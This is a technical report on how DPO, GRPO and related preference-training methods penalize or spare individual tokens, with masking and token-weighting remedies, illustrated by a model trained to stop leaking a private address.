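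The opening's probability can still change. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* makes the general point that a token with no direct weight in the loss is still affected indirectly, by gradients through shared parameters. If $g_p$, $g_a$ and $g_b$ are the gradients of the three log-probabilities, one update changes the opening's log-probability by about $C\,(\langle g_p,g_a\rangle-\langle g_p,g_b\rangle)$, which can be positive or negative.

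At the first token where the responses differ, the contexts are still identical, so the reward lowers every other token's score by as much as the penalty raises it. These direct effects on the scores cancel and cause no squeezing. Displacement can still occur, however. "No" and "Never" also had identical contexts, yet "Yes" became more likely because the hidden embedding changed.

Under some of the remedies described earlier, the reward and penalty on the opening no longer cancel exactly. DPO-Positive, Gate-DPO and a chosen-likelihood term all weight the chosen response more heavily than the rejected one, so the opening gets a small net reward. Variants of DPO that divide each log-probability by the response's length leave a net penalty on the opening if the rejected response is shorter.

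GRPO needs stricter conditions. If all $G$ responses in a group begin with the same token, the reward part of the first update gives that token a total coefficient proportional to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} n_i\,\hat A_i,$$

where $n_i$ is the weight of each token in response $i$. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the total is zero when all the weights are equal, as they are in libraries that average over all the group's tokens. The original formula divides by length and breaks this balance. In the earlier group of eight, if the six safe profiles have 180 tokens and the two leaking ones have 200, a tenth of the reward on the opening remains. Later updates on the same batch cancel only until clipping removes the terms for some responses and not others.

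If only some responses in the group share an opening, that opening gets the sum of those responses' advantages. Suppose two of the six safe answers are refusals, and the other four and both leaking profiles begin with "Here is a profile of". With equal token weights, those words get a total of about 4 × 0.58 − 2 × 1.73 = −1.15, and the refusals get +1.15. The update therefore penalizes an opening that the harmless newsletter profile also needs.

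In gradient ascent nothing cancels, because there is no chosen response.

### Removing the address or refusing the request

For the leaked profile, the chosen response could be the same profile without the address, or it could be a refusal. The table shows what DPO does to the 200 rejected tokens in each case.

| Chosen response | Tokens that cancel | Tokens still penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Profile without the address, which came last | 180 facts | 20 address tokens |
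| Profile without the address, which came after 120 tokens | 120 facts | 20 address tokens, and 60 facts that the chosen response partly offsets |
| Refusal | none | all 200 |

Training on the edited profile teaches the model to leave out the address, while training on the refusal teaches it to turn down the whole request, including the part that asked for public facts. A refusal is the right choice if the user asked only for the address.

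Training on the refusal pair may also do little to make the model less likely to give the address. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) proves, under simplifying assumptions, that when DPO contrasts refusals with harmful responses, its gradient stays concentrated on the first few tokens throughout training. The model then mostly learns how to begin its response, so if a user gets it to start the profile anyway, the address could be almost as likely as before training. An edited pair puts the contrast where the address begins.

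When the address comes in the middle, the 60 facts after it are a problem because both responses contain them, but in different contexts. With the invented probabilities from the earlier example of a shared ending, 60 such words would lower the chosen response's log-probability by 1.2, more than the gain of 1 where the responses diverge. The simplest solution is to cut the rejected response off after the address and the chosen response after the sentence that replaces it.

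### Editing the rejected answer

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues introduced a general method for making such pairs in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024). They sampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to 32,000 prompts and asked GPT-4-turbo to improve each answer with minimal changes. They used the original as the rejected response and the revision as the chosen one.

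On average, a revision and its original had 43% of their distinct tokens in common, only slightly more than the 39% for two answers that Llama wrote independently. In one example, the revision corrects a count of Paris restaurants from two to three, but it also rewords the first sentence and adds a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. Exact cancellation ends within that first sentence. GPT-4-turbo was instructed to improve clarity and engagement as well as correctness, which encourages this kind of rewriting.

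To test whether closeness matters, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues also built pairs in which GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen response from scratch, and pairs of two Llama answers that GPT-4-turbo ranked. They trained Llama on each dataset with DPO and with their own loss, APO-zero:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma(\hat r_w)+\sigma(\hat r_l).$$

It rewards the chosen response and penalizes the rejected one in separate terms, so a wider gap between the two can't make up for a fall in the chosen response's probability. The table shows the average change in accuracy over 18 checkpoints, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

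| Pairs | DPO, June version | DPO, August version | APO-zero, June version | APO-zero, August version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo revises Llama's answer | −1.68 | +2.77 | +2.93 | +4.39 |
| GPT-4-turbo writes a new answer | −6.94 | −4.40 | −2.72 | −12.02 |
| GPT-4-turbo ranks two Llama answers | +0.56 | +2.71 | +0.02 | +2.19 |

Revisions worked far better than new answers by the same model under both losses. But with plain DPO, they had no clear advantage over pairs of Llama's own answers, which take much less work to produce. The advantage appeared when the loss also raised the probability of the chosen response. The benchmark measures general ability, so these results are not direct evidence about safety.

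### Branching at the first wrong step

A wrong solution to a math problem is often correct until one step. Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, collected wrong solutions from the model they wanted to train and had people or GPT-4 find the first wrong step in each. They let the model continue several times from the last correct step. If a continuation reached the right answer, they used its first step as the chosen response and the original wrong step as the rejected one.

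Step-DPO puts the correct steps before the branch into the prompt. By the derivation above, this changes nothing, because plain DPO would treat a shared opening the same way. Step-DPO differs in discarding everything after the branch, where identical words in the two responses could produce opposing updates.

With 5,000 training examples, Step-DPO raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model on the MATH benchmark from 61.7% to 64.1%, compared with 62.5% for DPO. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 54.8% before training, 55.0% with DPO and 55.8% with Step-DPO. The smaller model therefore solved about 40 more of the 5,000 test problems with Step-DPO than with DPO.

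The source of the correction also mattered. The smaller model reached only 55.1% when GPT-4 wrote the correct steps. Lai and colleagues explain that the model being trained is unlikely to generate GPT-4's wording, which makes that wording hard to learn. For the profile, this suggests sampling several continuations from the model being trained, starting after the last public fact, and keeping one that omits the address, instead of asking a stronger model to rewrite the passage.

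Later methods keep the branching but find or use the steps differently. *GPO* (2025) branches at steps that strongly affect the outcome, and it scored 1 to 7 percentage points above plain DPO on all seven reported measures. In *Full-Step-DPO* (2025), Xu, Mao and colleagues object that Step-DPO ignores every step but the first wrong one and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They train a reward model to score all the steps.

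*Step-Controlled DPO* instead generates rejected solutions that start to go wrong at a step the developer has chosen, so nobody has to search for the error. A safety team could likewise create a rejected response by adding an invented address to a safe profile, which would also avoid handling real private data. But the model may assign the added text a very low probability, which would worsen squeezing after the first differing token.

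### Pairs of single decisive tokens

Microsoft narrowed the contrast to one token when it trained Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) calls the method pivotal token search. It estimates the model's chance of success from different points in an answer by sampling many completions from each point and checking them against a known solution or software tests. If the chance changes sharply across a stretch of text, the search splits the stretch in two and repeats the test on each half, until it reaches single tokens. The prompt for each pair contains everything before the decisive token. The chosen response is a single token that raises the chance of success, and the rejected response is one that lowers it.

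A decisive token is often not a mistake. In one of the report's examples, two ways of solving an equation are equally valid, but the model succeeds more often with one of them. In the profile, the decisive token might be "lives" in "She lives", if the model nearly always follows it with the address. Penalizing "lives" there would prevent the leak but also discourage a harmless sentence about which city the colleague lives in.

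Training on about 250,000 of these pairs, nearly all from question answering, mathematics and code, raised Phi-4's accuracy on the science benchmark GPQA from 47.3% to 53.6%. A round of whole-response DPO alone reached 52.4%. On DROP, a reading test, the single-token pairs raised the score from 82.8 to 86.1, while whole-response DPO lowered it to 71.8. The drop could be collateral damage, but the two rounds used different data, and according to the report, the DROP score is a poor measure of the model's actual answers. Only 3,000 of the single-token pairs came from the category that included safety data, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method makes a model safer.

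### When close pairs lower the chosen response

Making the two responses more alike seems to risk the displacement described earlier. When Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive, they suggested that pairs with few word changes cause it. But in the UltraFeedback experiment by Razin and colleagues, edit distance did not predict displacement. In the subsets they selected by edit distance, the few drops in the preferred response's probability were small.

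Edit distance poorly predicts whether the penalty will spread to the chosen response, because it ignores where the changes are and how the model represents the text. Two refusals can use different words and still have similar hidden embeddings. If the address comes last, the 180 tokens that the edited profile shares with the original all cancel. The risk comes from the text after the first difference, where similar contexts can carry the penalty over to the chosen response.

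Razin and colleagues' test doesn't settle the question for contrastive pairs, though. UltraFeedback mostly pairs separate answers, and D'Oosterlinck and colleagues found that the two answers shared only 18% of their distinct tokens in the subset the researchers used. Even the closest pairs in such a dataset may differ much more than two copies of one profile.

In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied much closer pairs. Their models turn medical messages and scientific abstracts into structured records, and a rejected record may contain just one wrong label or link. They argue that DPO can widen the gap between such records while making the correct label less likely. To prevent this, they add a reward for tokens in the chosen record when the model's confidence in them is below 0.87.

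Lowering the threshold to 0.25, which withdraws the reward from many uncertain tokens, reduced the average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) by 18.3 points on the medical data and 4.3 on the scientific data. Replacing the default method of constructing rejected records with another lowered the score by only about one point. For these nearly identical pairs, rewarding the chosen response mattered much more than which error the rejected one contained.

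D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. Training on their revised pairs with APO-zero raised average accuracy, but training on the same pairs with a loss that lowers the probability of both responses reduced it by 5.2 and 3.6 points on the two versions of the benchmark. DPO behaved like APO-zero at first, then more like the loss that lowers both.

A developer who uses close pairs should therefore cut off the shared ending and add some support for the chosen continuation. It may also help to replace the address with a harmless sentence of similar length, because deleting the address makes the rejected response longer than the chosen one, which tends to raise the CHES score.

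### Finding, editing and resampling

Safety researchers have used edited responses for years. As D'Oosterlinck and colleagues note, Bai and colleagues had a model revise its answers according to written principles in 2022, although they weren't trying to keep the changes small. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs* (Campbell, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that could supply edited pairs in bulk. One small add-on to a language model identifies which of six kinds of harm a response contains, such as social bias or violence, and another writes a corrected version.

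Campbell and colleagues did not design these corrections to be minimal. They trained the add-ons on existing datasets in which the "correction" is a different, safe answer to the same prompt. An add-on trained this way can learn to replace a response instead of repairing it. The judges compared the corrected and original responses on a single kind of harm, which the researchers acknowledge could miss other qualities, such as relevance. The system also handles only one harm per response. The researchers used only supervised training and left DPO to future work.

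Ordinary Granite models, prompted to make the corrections, performed about as well as the trained add-ons, so a developer may not need a specialized editor. The developer should still compare each edit with the original and discard edits that change much more than the fault. None of the studies cited here compares minimally edited safety pairs with refusal pairs on both leaks and lost benign content.

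Cancellation also protects any fault that the editor misses. If the profile contains a private phone number as well as the address, and the editor removes only the address, the number stays in both responses. If the number comes before the address, it gets no direct penalty, and a chosen-likelihood term would make the model more likely to produce it. A whole-response penalty would have discouraged it. Edited pairs therefore need a second safety check on the chosen response.

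Finding the fault takes little work when a program can search for it, as with a known address. Otherwise, the developer needs people, a judge model or repeated sampling. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a Step-DPO baseline that labels each step using at least eight completions, so a ten-step answer needs at least 80. Pivotal token search can locate one decisive token among 200 with about ten estimates, which takes about 1,000 completions if each estimate uses 100. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes CausalFlow, which changes individual steps to find the one that caused a failure, then keeps the wrong and corrected steps as a pair.

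The developer then has to produce and check a replacement, and sample new pairs once the model has changed enough that its old answers are unlikely. Dutulescu and colleagues say the main drawback of Step-DPO is the work of locating errors and resampling. Some faults can't be edited out. Each sentence of a scam email may be ordinary on its own, and removing any one still leaves a scam.

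## Masking benign text out of the penalty

*Masking* removes selected tokens from the loss but leaves them visible to the model as context. Unlike editing a rejected response, it only requires someone to find the fault, not write a replacement for it. For the leaked profile, a developer labels the 20 address tokens as harmful and the 180 other tokens as benign, sets the loss on the benign tokens to zero, and trains as before. The model still reads the benign tokens when it computes the probability of the address, so the penalty applies in the context where the model leaked it. If the developer deleted the benign tokens instead, the model would learn to avoid opening a response with an address, which it would not have done anyway.

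### How a mask changes the loss

Let $a_{w,t}$ be the change that training has made to the log-probability of the chosen response's $t$-th token,

$$a_{w,t}=\log\pi_\theta(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t})-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,t}\mid x,y_{w,<t}),$$

and let $a_{l,t}$ be the same for the rejected response. The masks $u_t$ and $v_t$ are 1 for tokens that stay in the loss and 0 for the others. Masked DPO then minimizes

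$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}=-\mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t u_t\,a_{w,t}-\beta\sum_t v_t\,a_{l,t}\Big)\Big].$$

If every mask value $v_t$ is 1, this is plain DPO. Otherwise, each rejected token has the coefficient $-\beta\,v_t\,\sigma(\tilde r_l-\tilde r_w)$, where $\tilde r_w$ and $\tilde r_l$ are the two masked sums multiplied by $\beta$. The coefficient is zero for fact tokens and negative for address tokens.

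The mask also changes when the penalty fades, because the factor $\sigma(\tilde r_l-\tilde r_w)$ now depends only on the tokens that remain, as *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* points out. Suppose the chosen response is a refusal, $\beta$ is 0.1, and training has lowered the log-probability of each of the 180 benign tokens by 0.1 without affecting the address or the refusal. With the mask, the factor is still 0.5, but under plain DPO it has already dropped to 0.14, which weakens the penalty on the address before the address has become any less likely.

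However, masking can do harm on an edited pair. If the chosen response is the same profile without the address, the shared facts cancel out under plain DPO. Masking them only in the rejected response removes their penalty but keeps their reward. The loss can then fall because the facts become more likely. A rise of 0.1 in each log-probability again brings the factor down to 0.14, even if the address is no less likely. A developer should therefore mask a shared opening in both responses or in neither.

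The mask removes the direct penalty on the facts, but the penalty on the address still spreads to similar contexts, and the squeezing effect still occurs at the address tokens.

### Sparing correct sentences

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) masked sentences in both the chosen and rejected responses to make a model's answers more factual. They sampled 32 answers to each question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The annotation model ANAH-v2 then gave every sentence one of four labels: no facts, no hallucination, contradictory or unverifiable. Sentences with either of the first two labels counted as correct. The answer with the highest share of correct sentences became the chosen response, and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. The loss ignored incorrect sentences in the chosen response and correct sentences in the rejected one.

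They trained on 8,046 questions and tested on 177 about topics absent from training. The table shows ANAH-v2's total counts for the test answers.

| Model | Correct sentences | Incorrect sentences | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 461 | 476 | 49.2% |
| DPO on the same pairs | 447 | 206 | 68.4% |
| Mask-DPO | 548 | 161 | 77.5% |

Plain DPO removed more than half of the incorrect sentences, but the model also produced slightly fewer correct ones than before. With masks, it produced 19% more correct sentences than before. We would expect this pattern if the whole-response penalty suppresses accurate statements. But Gu and colleagues applied both masks together, so some or all of the gain could come from no longer rewarding false sentences in chosen answers.

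ANAH-v2 both labelled the training data and scored the answers, which may inflate the results. Under FactScore, a separate evaluator, 23.4% of facts were correct for DPO and 25.6% for Mask-DPO, and the number of correct facts per answer was nearly the same, at 5.7 and 5.9. DPO-Positive, which supports the chosen response without a mask, scored 67.1% on the ANAH-v2 measure, about the same as plain DPO.

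Label quality may matter even more than the mask. FactTune, an earlier method, also uses plain DPO but builds its pairs with FactScore, and it reached only 56.8%. Gu and colleagues' own DPO run scored 11.6 percentage points higher, and they attribute most of that difference to the labelling model. The masks added 9.1 points.

In a separate biography-writing test, Mask-DPO raised the share of correct facts from 30.3% to 39.4%. But the number of correct facts per biography fell from 16.8 to 12.2, because the model stated fewer facts overall. The model therefore left out correct information even though the masks spared correct sentences from the penalty. The test did not include the plain DPO run, so the masks may still have reduced these omissions.

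These experiments test factuality and don't measure how models respond to harmful requests. Masking is also easier for factuality, because an annotator can check most sentences one at a time against a reference document.

### Ignoring risky text or penalizing it

Masks can also cover the harmful text. In pretraining, the first stage of training on a large corpus, the ordinary loss raises the probability of every token, including toxic ones. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, introduced SLUNG, which labels high-risk spans and either masks those tokens or penalizes them with the unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues. In both versions, the model learns to predict the harmless text that follows, so it has to use the toxic text without learning to write it.

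The researchers repeated the last stretch of pretraining for OLMo 1B, about 4 billion tokens, after mixing in 212 million tokens from Reddit documents that had failed a toxicity filter. A classifier rated 34 million of these tokens as definitely toxic and 81 million as possibly toxic. The masked version ignored both groups. The penalized version targeted only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalizing the possibly toxic ones slightly degraded the model. Masking harmless text by mistake only leaves the model with less text to learn from, but penalizing it teaches the model to avoid normal writing.

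Both versions wrote less toxic text than a model trained normally on all the Reddit data. They also represented toxicity better, since a simple classifier that read their internal states recognized toxic comments more accurately. The masked version kept a better balance between understanding and generation as the amount of toxic text increased.

The penalty appears to have made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. On new, non-toxic Reddit text, perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 17.1 for the masked version, 17.4 for normal training and 17.9 for the penalized version. The normal and penalized versions differ only in how they treat the definitely toxic tokens, and leaving those tokens out did no harm in the masked version, so the increase probably comes from the penalty itself. All the versions scored almost the same on the general pretraining corpus,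 so a broad language test would have missed the damage.

In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 1B on facts about invented authors and treated the authors' names as high-risk. They then asked the model questions about these authors.

| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| All tokens | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
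| Names penalized | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. Masking the names was almost as effective as penalizing them, although both versions answered fewer questions correctly than the model trained on all tokens.

This doesn't mean that a developer could ignore the address in the leaked profile, because the authors were invented and the model had no earlier knowledge of them to suppress. If a model has already memorized an address, skipping those tokens in training probably won't make it forget. For a rejected response, it makes more sense to mask the benign part and keep the penalty on the harmful part.

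### Where the labels can come from

Some masks don't require anyone to label harm. In sparse preference optimization, which Yuan and colleagues outline as a possible response to gradient entanglement, the model learns the mask during training. Each token has a learned score $s$ and stays in the loss only if the score reaches a threshold $r$:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\sum_t\mathbf 1[s_{w,t}\ge r]\,a_{w,t}-\sum_t\mathbf 1[s_{l,t}\ge r]\,a_{l,t}\Big)+\gamma N.$$

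Here $N$ is the number of tokens that stay in the loss, and $\gamma$ is the penalty for each one. A steep logistic function replaces the threshold during training, because a hard threshold gives no useful gradient.

The sparsity term favors masks that keep only a few tokens that separate the two responses well, but those tokens need not be the harmful ones. If the chosen response is a refusal, the words "Sorry" and "Here" may separate the pair so well that the mask leaves the harmful text, such as an address, out of the loss.

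*Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* uses a simpler rule. It counts the tokens in 4,000 training pairs and masks every token type that makes up more than 0.2% of them, in both the chosen and rejected responses. This removes about 50 types, mostly common words such as "the", punctuation and formatting marks. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general answer quality, the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 50.4% with plain DPO to 53.1% with masking. Masking 50 random types gave 50.2%. The results depend on the threshold. Masking about 25 types gave 48.2% and masking about 100 gave 42.7%, both worse than plain DPO.

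The paper doesn't test safety, and a token's frequency is a poor guide to whether it is harmful. In the paper's audit of three tokenizers, the frequent types covered 36% to 41% of the tokens in responses. At a similar rate, a mask of frequent types would leave the penalty on more than 100 of the profile's 180 benign tokens. The audit's lists of frequent types also include single digits, so a mask built from them could exempt part of the house number from the penalty.

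Other methods are designed to locate the harmful parts of a response. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* (2025) uses a guardrail model, a classifier that normally judges complete responses. Every few words, the classifier estimates the probability that the response so far is safe. Fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate the high-scoring parts and keeps it close to its original behaviour on the low-scoring parts. When all the training data were harmful, the model gave safe responses to 89.4% of the prompts in AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. Using the same guardrail to filter out whole examples gave 79.2%.

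These scores would need adjustment before they could guide a penalty. Each score applies to everything written so far, so the facts after an address could score badly because of the address. Penalizing all low-scoring text would then penalize those facts too. A developer could instead penalize only the words where the score drops sharply, though the paper does not test this.

In *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one model on harmful examples and another on good examples of the task. They rank tokens by how much more likely each is under the first model than under the second, and mask the highest-ranked tokens during fine-tuning. The same ranking could identify the tokens to penalize in a rejected response. Li, Liu and colleagues also tried masking the first five tokens of every response, where they had seen the largest shifts towards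 unsafe behaviour. This made the model safer but worse at its task, because the opening words of good answers also carry useful information.

Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, had less success with a similar comparison. They tried to find harmful words by comparing an uncensored model with a safety-trained version of it, and then by asking a strong language model to mark them, but neither approach was good enough when they checked the labels by hand. For their dataset, FineHarm, they instead had a language model label whole sentences, then marked the content words, such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, in each harmful sentence. In the harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46% of sentences and 33% of words are labeled harmful. A monitor trained on these labels can also supply graded weights for DPO instead of a strict mask.

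Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Answers*, score a model's reasoning and its answer separately, as Kim and Kumar did. This can keep safe reasoning from being penalized for an unsafe answer, but the two rarely occurred together. When the researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model harmful prompts from the StrongREJECT benchmark, only 1.3% of its responses had safe reasoning and an unsafe answer, while 25.2% had unsafe reasoning and a safe answer. On prompts like these, separate scores mostly expose unsafe reasoning that a safe answer would have hidden.

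Reasoning is also harder to label than answers. All six safety judges that Yun and colleagues tested were 5 to 24 percentage points less accurate on reasoning. The finer division also didn't prevent over-refusal. After training, the model complied with 74.4% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, down from 95.6%. Without an extra term that kept it close to its original behaviour on harmless prompts, it complied with 37.2%.

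### What labelling errors cost

If a labeller finds 90% of harmful tokens and wrongly flags 5% of benign ones, the penalty applies to 18 of the 20 address tokens and 9 of the 180 benign tokens in the profile. The table also gives the total push on the model's output scores, using the invented probabilities from the beginning of the report. These are 0.9 for benign tokens and 0.3 for address tokens, or 0.95 for address tokens if the model has memorized the address.

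| | No mask | Mask with these errors |
|---|---|---|
| Address tokens penalized | 20 | 18 |
| Benign tokens penalized | 180 | 9 |
| Push on the address, not memorized | 28 | 25.2 |
| Push on the address, memorized | 2 | 1.8 |
| Push on the benign text | 36 | 1.8 |

Even this imperfect mask removes 95% of the direct push on the benign text and keeps 90% of the push on the address. But if the model has memorized the address, half of the remaining push still falls on benign text.

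The result also depends on how much of the response is harmful. In a 2,000-token report with the same 20-token address, the labeller would flag 99 benign tokens and 18 harmful ones, so about 85% of the penalized tokens would be benign. Long responses therefore need a labeller with a much lower false-alarm rate.

Average error rates can also hide how errors cluster. If every address is 20 tokens long, a labeller that misses two tokens in each address and one that misses every tenth address entirely both find 90% of harmful tokens. Training with the first labeller still penalizes most of each address, which may be enough to stop the model from writing it, while training with the second leaves one leaked address in ten unpenalized. Developers should also measure how many harmful responses contain no flagged tokens.

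Sentence labels produce a different kind of clustered error. If the address and the colleague's job title are in the same sentence, the penalty covers both. Gu and colleagues suggest that labeling clauses or phrases would work better than labeling sentences, but they note a lack of annotators that can do this.

### Harm that no single span contains

Suppose a rejected profile has no address, but mentions that the colleague leaves work at ten on Thursdays, that she walks home along the canal and that the path is unlit. Each sentence is harmless, but together they tell a stalker where to wait. A labeller that judges sentences separately will mark them all as benign. Every $v_t$ is then zero, and the masked loss becomes

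$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t u_t\,a_{w,t}\Big),$$

which only rewards the chosen response. The rejected response gets no direct penalty, as in supervised refusal training. A whole-response penalty would at least have made this combination less likely. Yun and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their method, since reasoning and an answer that are each safe can become harmful together. They suggest adding a score for the full response.

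Whether a response is harmful can also depend on the request. A list of the colleague's public talks is fine for a conference programme, but not for someone who has just said he wants to corner her. A labeller that sees only the response will find nothing wrong with the list, but one that also sees the request should mark every token as harmful. The penalty then falls on the whole response again, and it can also make the model less likely to provide the list for a conference programme.

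Some words cause a similar problem because their harm comes from their effect on the rest of the response. FineHarm's rule leaves function words out of the harmful labels, although removing "not" can turn a safety warning into dangerous advice. In one of the dataset's examples, a response calls poaching illegal and then uses "However" to introduce a step-by-step guide to it. An opening such as "Here is a profile of" looks benign too, but it commits the model to answering. Masking it protects wording the model needs to answer harmless requests, but removes the direct penalty on the decision to comply.

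FineHarm gives a rough idea of how often sentence labels disagree with whole-response labels. Li, Sheng and colleagues kept a harmful response only if at least one of its sentences was labelled harmful, and a benign response only if none was. The number of harmful responses fell from 14,064 to 12,837, and the number of benign ones from 29,564 to 16,245. If this filter accounts for all the removals, 9% of the harmful responses had no sentence labelled harmful, and 45% of the benign ones had at least one. Some of these disagreements must be labelling mistakes, so 9% is not an estimate of how often harm is spread across a response rather than contained in a single sentence.

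Discarding such cases makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes examples of spread-out harm from the training data. A developer who uses masks should therefore also run a judge on the whole response. If the judge finds the response unsafe but the labeller flags nothing, a person can check whether the labeller missed a harmful span. If there is none, the developer can pair the response with a refusal and penalize all of it, accepting the risk to benign content.

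## Weighting rejected tokens in preference training

A mask either keeps the penalty on a token or removes it, so someone has to decide which tokens are harmful. A *token weight* is a number that scales how strongly training penalizes or rewards one token, so it can reduce a penalty without removing it. It also needs no harm label, because a program can compute it from gradients or probabilities. But none of the scores used to set these weights measures harm directly, and each can fail in a different way.

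### Comparing gradients in GAW-PO

Gradient entanglement lowers the chosen response's probability when rejected tokens have gradients similar to its own. GAW-PO, the method of Dutulescu and colleagues, weakens the penalty on exactly those tokens. It uses the masked DPO loss from the previous section, but keeps every chosen token at full weight and gives each rejected token a fractional weight $v_t$:

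$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t a_{w,t}-\beta\sum_t v_t\,a_{l,t}\Big).$$

As before, $a_{w,t}$ and $a_{l,t}$ are the changes that training has made to each token's log-probability. A program computes the weights once, before training:

1. It attaches an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, to the frozen model. It takes all gradients with respect to these 160 million or so parameters, because a separate gradient for every token over all 7 billion would cost too much.
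2. For each chosen response, it adds up the token gradients after dividing each by $2(1-p)$, where $p$ is the token's probability. Without this division, a few improbable tokens would dominate the sum, $g_{\text{pair}}$.
3. It averages these sums over the whole dataset to get $g_{\text{all}}$.
4. It compares each rejected token's gradient $g_t$ with both directions and keeps the larger inner product:

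$$s_t=\max\big(\langle g_t,g_{\text{pair}}\rangle,\ \langle g_t,g_{\text{all}}\rangle\big).$$

5. It divides each score by the largest absolute score in the same response and converts the result into a weight:

$$v_t=\sigma\Big(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\Big).$$

A high score means that penalizing the token would work against text that the chosen responses support, so the token gets a low weight.

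The fraction in the last formula always lies between −1 and 1, so the weights stay between 0.27 and 0.73. Dutulescu and colleagues describe weights close to 1 for tokens that conflict with the chosen response, but their formula can't produce them. The formula weakens the penalty on every rejected token and never removes it. A single extreme score can also shrink the differences between the other tokens' weights. If one token scores 100 and the rest score between −10 and 10, the rest get weights between 0.475 and 0.525.

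The earlier two-parameter example shows the effect on an update. The chosen gradient was $(1,\,0)$, and the rejected response had a benign part with gradient $(1.6,\,0)$ and a harmful part with gradient $(-0.1,\,1.323)$. If each part is one token, and we leave out the dataset average and the rescaling, the benign token has a score of 1.6 and a weight of 0.27, and the harmful token has a score of −0.1 and a weight of 0.52.

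| Change in log-probability | Full penalty | Weight of 0.489 on both parts | GAW-PO weights | Harmful part only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen response | −0.5 | +0.27 | +0.62 | +1.1 |
| Benign part | −0.8 | +0.43 | +0.99 | +1.76 |
| Harmful part | −1.7 | −0.88 | −0.96 | −1.86 |

GAW-PO lets the chosen response and the benign part of the rejected response become more likely, but the likelihood of the harmful part falls only a little over half as fast as under the full penalty. This is because the harmful part's gradient is nearly at right angles to the chosen response's gradient, and the formula gives such tokens about half the usual penalty. Halving the penalty on both parts of the rejected response also stops the chosen response from becoming less likely.

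In the leaked profile, the best possible weights would be 0.27 on every public fact and 0.73 on every address token. With the probabilities assumed earlier, the benign text would still receive 9.7 of its original 36 units of push. The address would receive only 1.5 units if the model had memorized it.

In Dutulescu and colleagues' examples, a token's weight depended on its context. In a rejected answer about chemical oxides, "acid" got a low weight where it was correct and a high one where it was wrong. Weights also tended to be highest where an error began and lower on the text that followed from it.

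The weights also depend on the chosen response. If it is an edited profile, its gradient should resemble those of the public facts, so the facts should get low weights. A refusal contains none of these facts, so its gradient may not protect them. If most chosen responses in the dataset are refusals, the dataset average may not protect them either, and the facts could get about the same weight as the address. GAW-PO would also leave at least 27% of the penalty on a rejected refusal like the one about the pyramid scheme.

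### How much the weights helped

Dutulescu and colleagues trained Olmo-3-7B, an open model that had already undergone supervised training, on about 209,000 preference pairs. They compared GAW-PO with seven other methods on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering, with three runs each. The closest competitor on average was the method from *TIS-DPO* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024), which computes token weights by comparing two models.

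| Benchmark | Before | DPO | TIS-DPO | GAW-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 11 | 39.86 | 41.02 | 41.34 | 41.99 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 44.40 | 45.45 | 45.33 | 49.81 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 20.30 | 21.36 | 21.88 | 24.78 |
| Omega (mathematics) | 11.53 | 12.27 | 12.33 | 11.60 |
| GPQA (science) | 31.47 | 33.26 | 34.08 | 29.76 |

GAW-PO scored highest on eight benchmarks, but BBH and LiveCodeBench account for nearly three quarters of its average gain over DPO. It scored lower on GPQA than the model had before preference training, and it gained almost nothing on Omega.

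The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights, because GAW-PO used a learning rate five times that of DPO and TIS-DPO. Another experiment gave GAW-PO and DPO the same learning rate and varied the DPO parameter $\beta$ from 0.2 down to 0.002. A smaller $\beta$ lets the model move further from its reference before the gradient becomes small. For the factor $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$ to fall from 0.5 to 0.1, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to grow by about 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1, and by about 1,100 when $\beta$ is 0.002.

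DPO and GAW-PO performed similarly at the larger values of $\beta$, so the higher learning rate may explain some of GAW-PO's lead in the table. DPO did best at a $\beta$ of around 0.02 and lost almost all its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO reached its best average at 0.002, 47.82, which was higher than DPO's at any setting, and its GPQA score recovered to 35.04.

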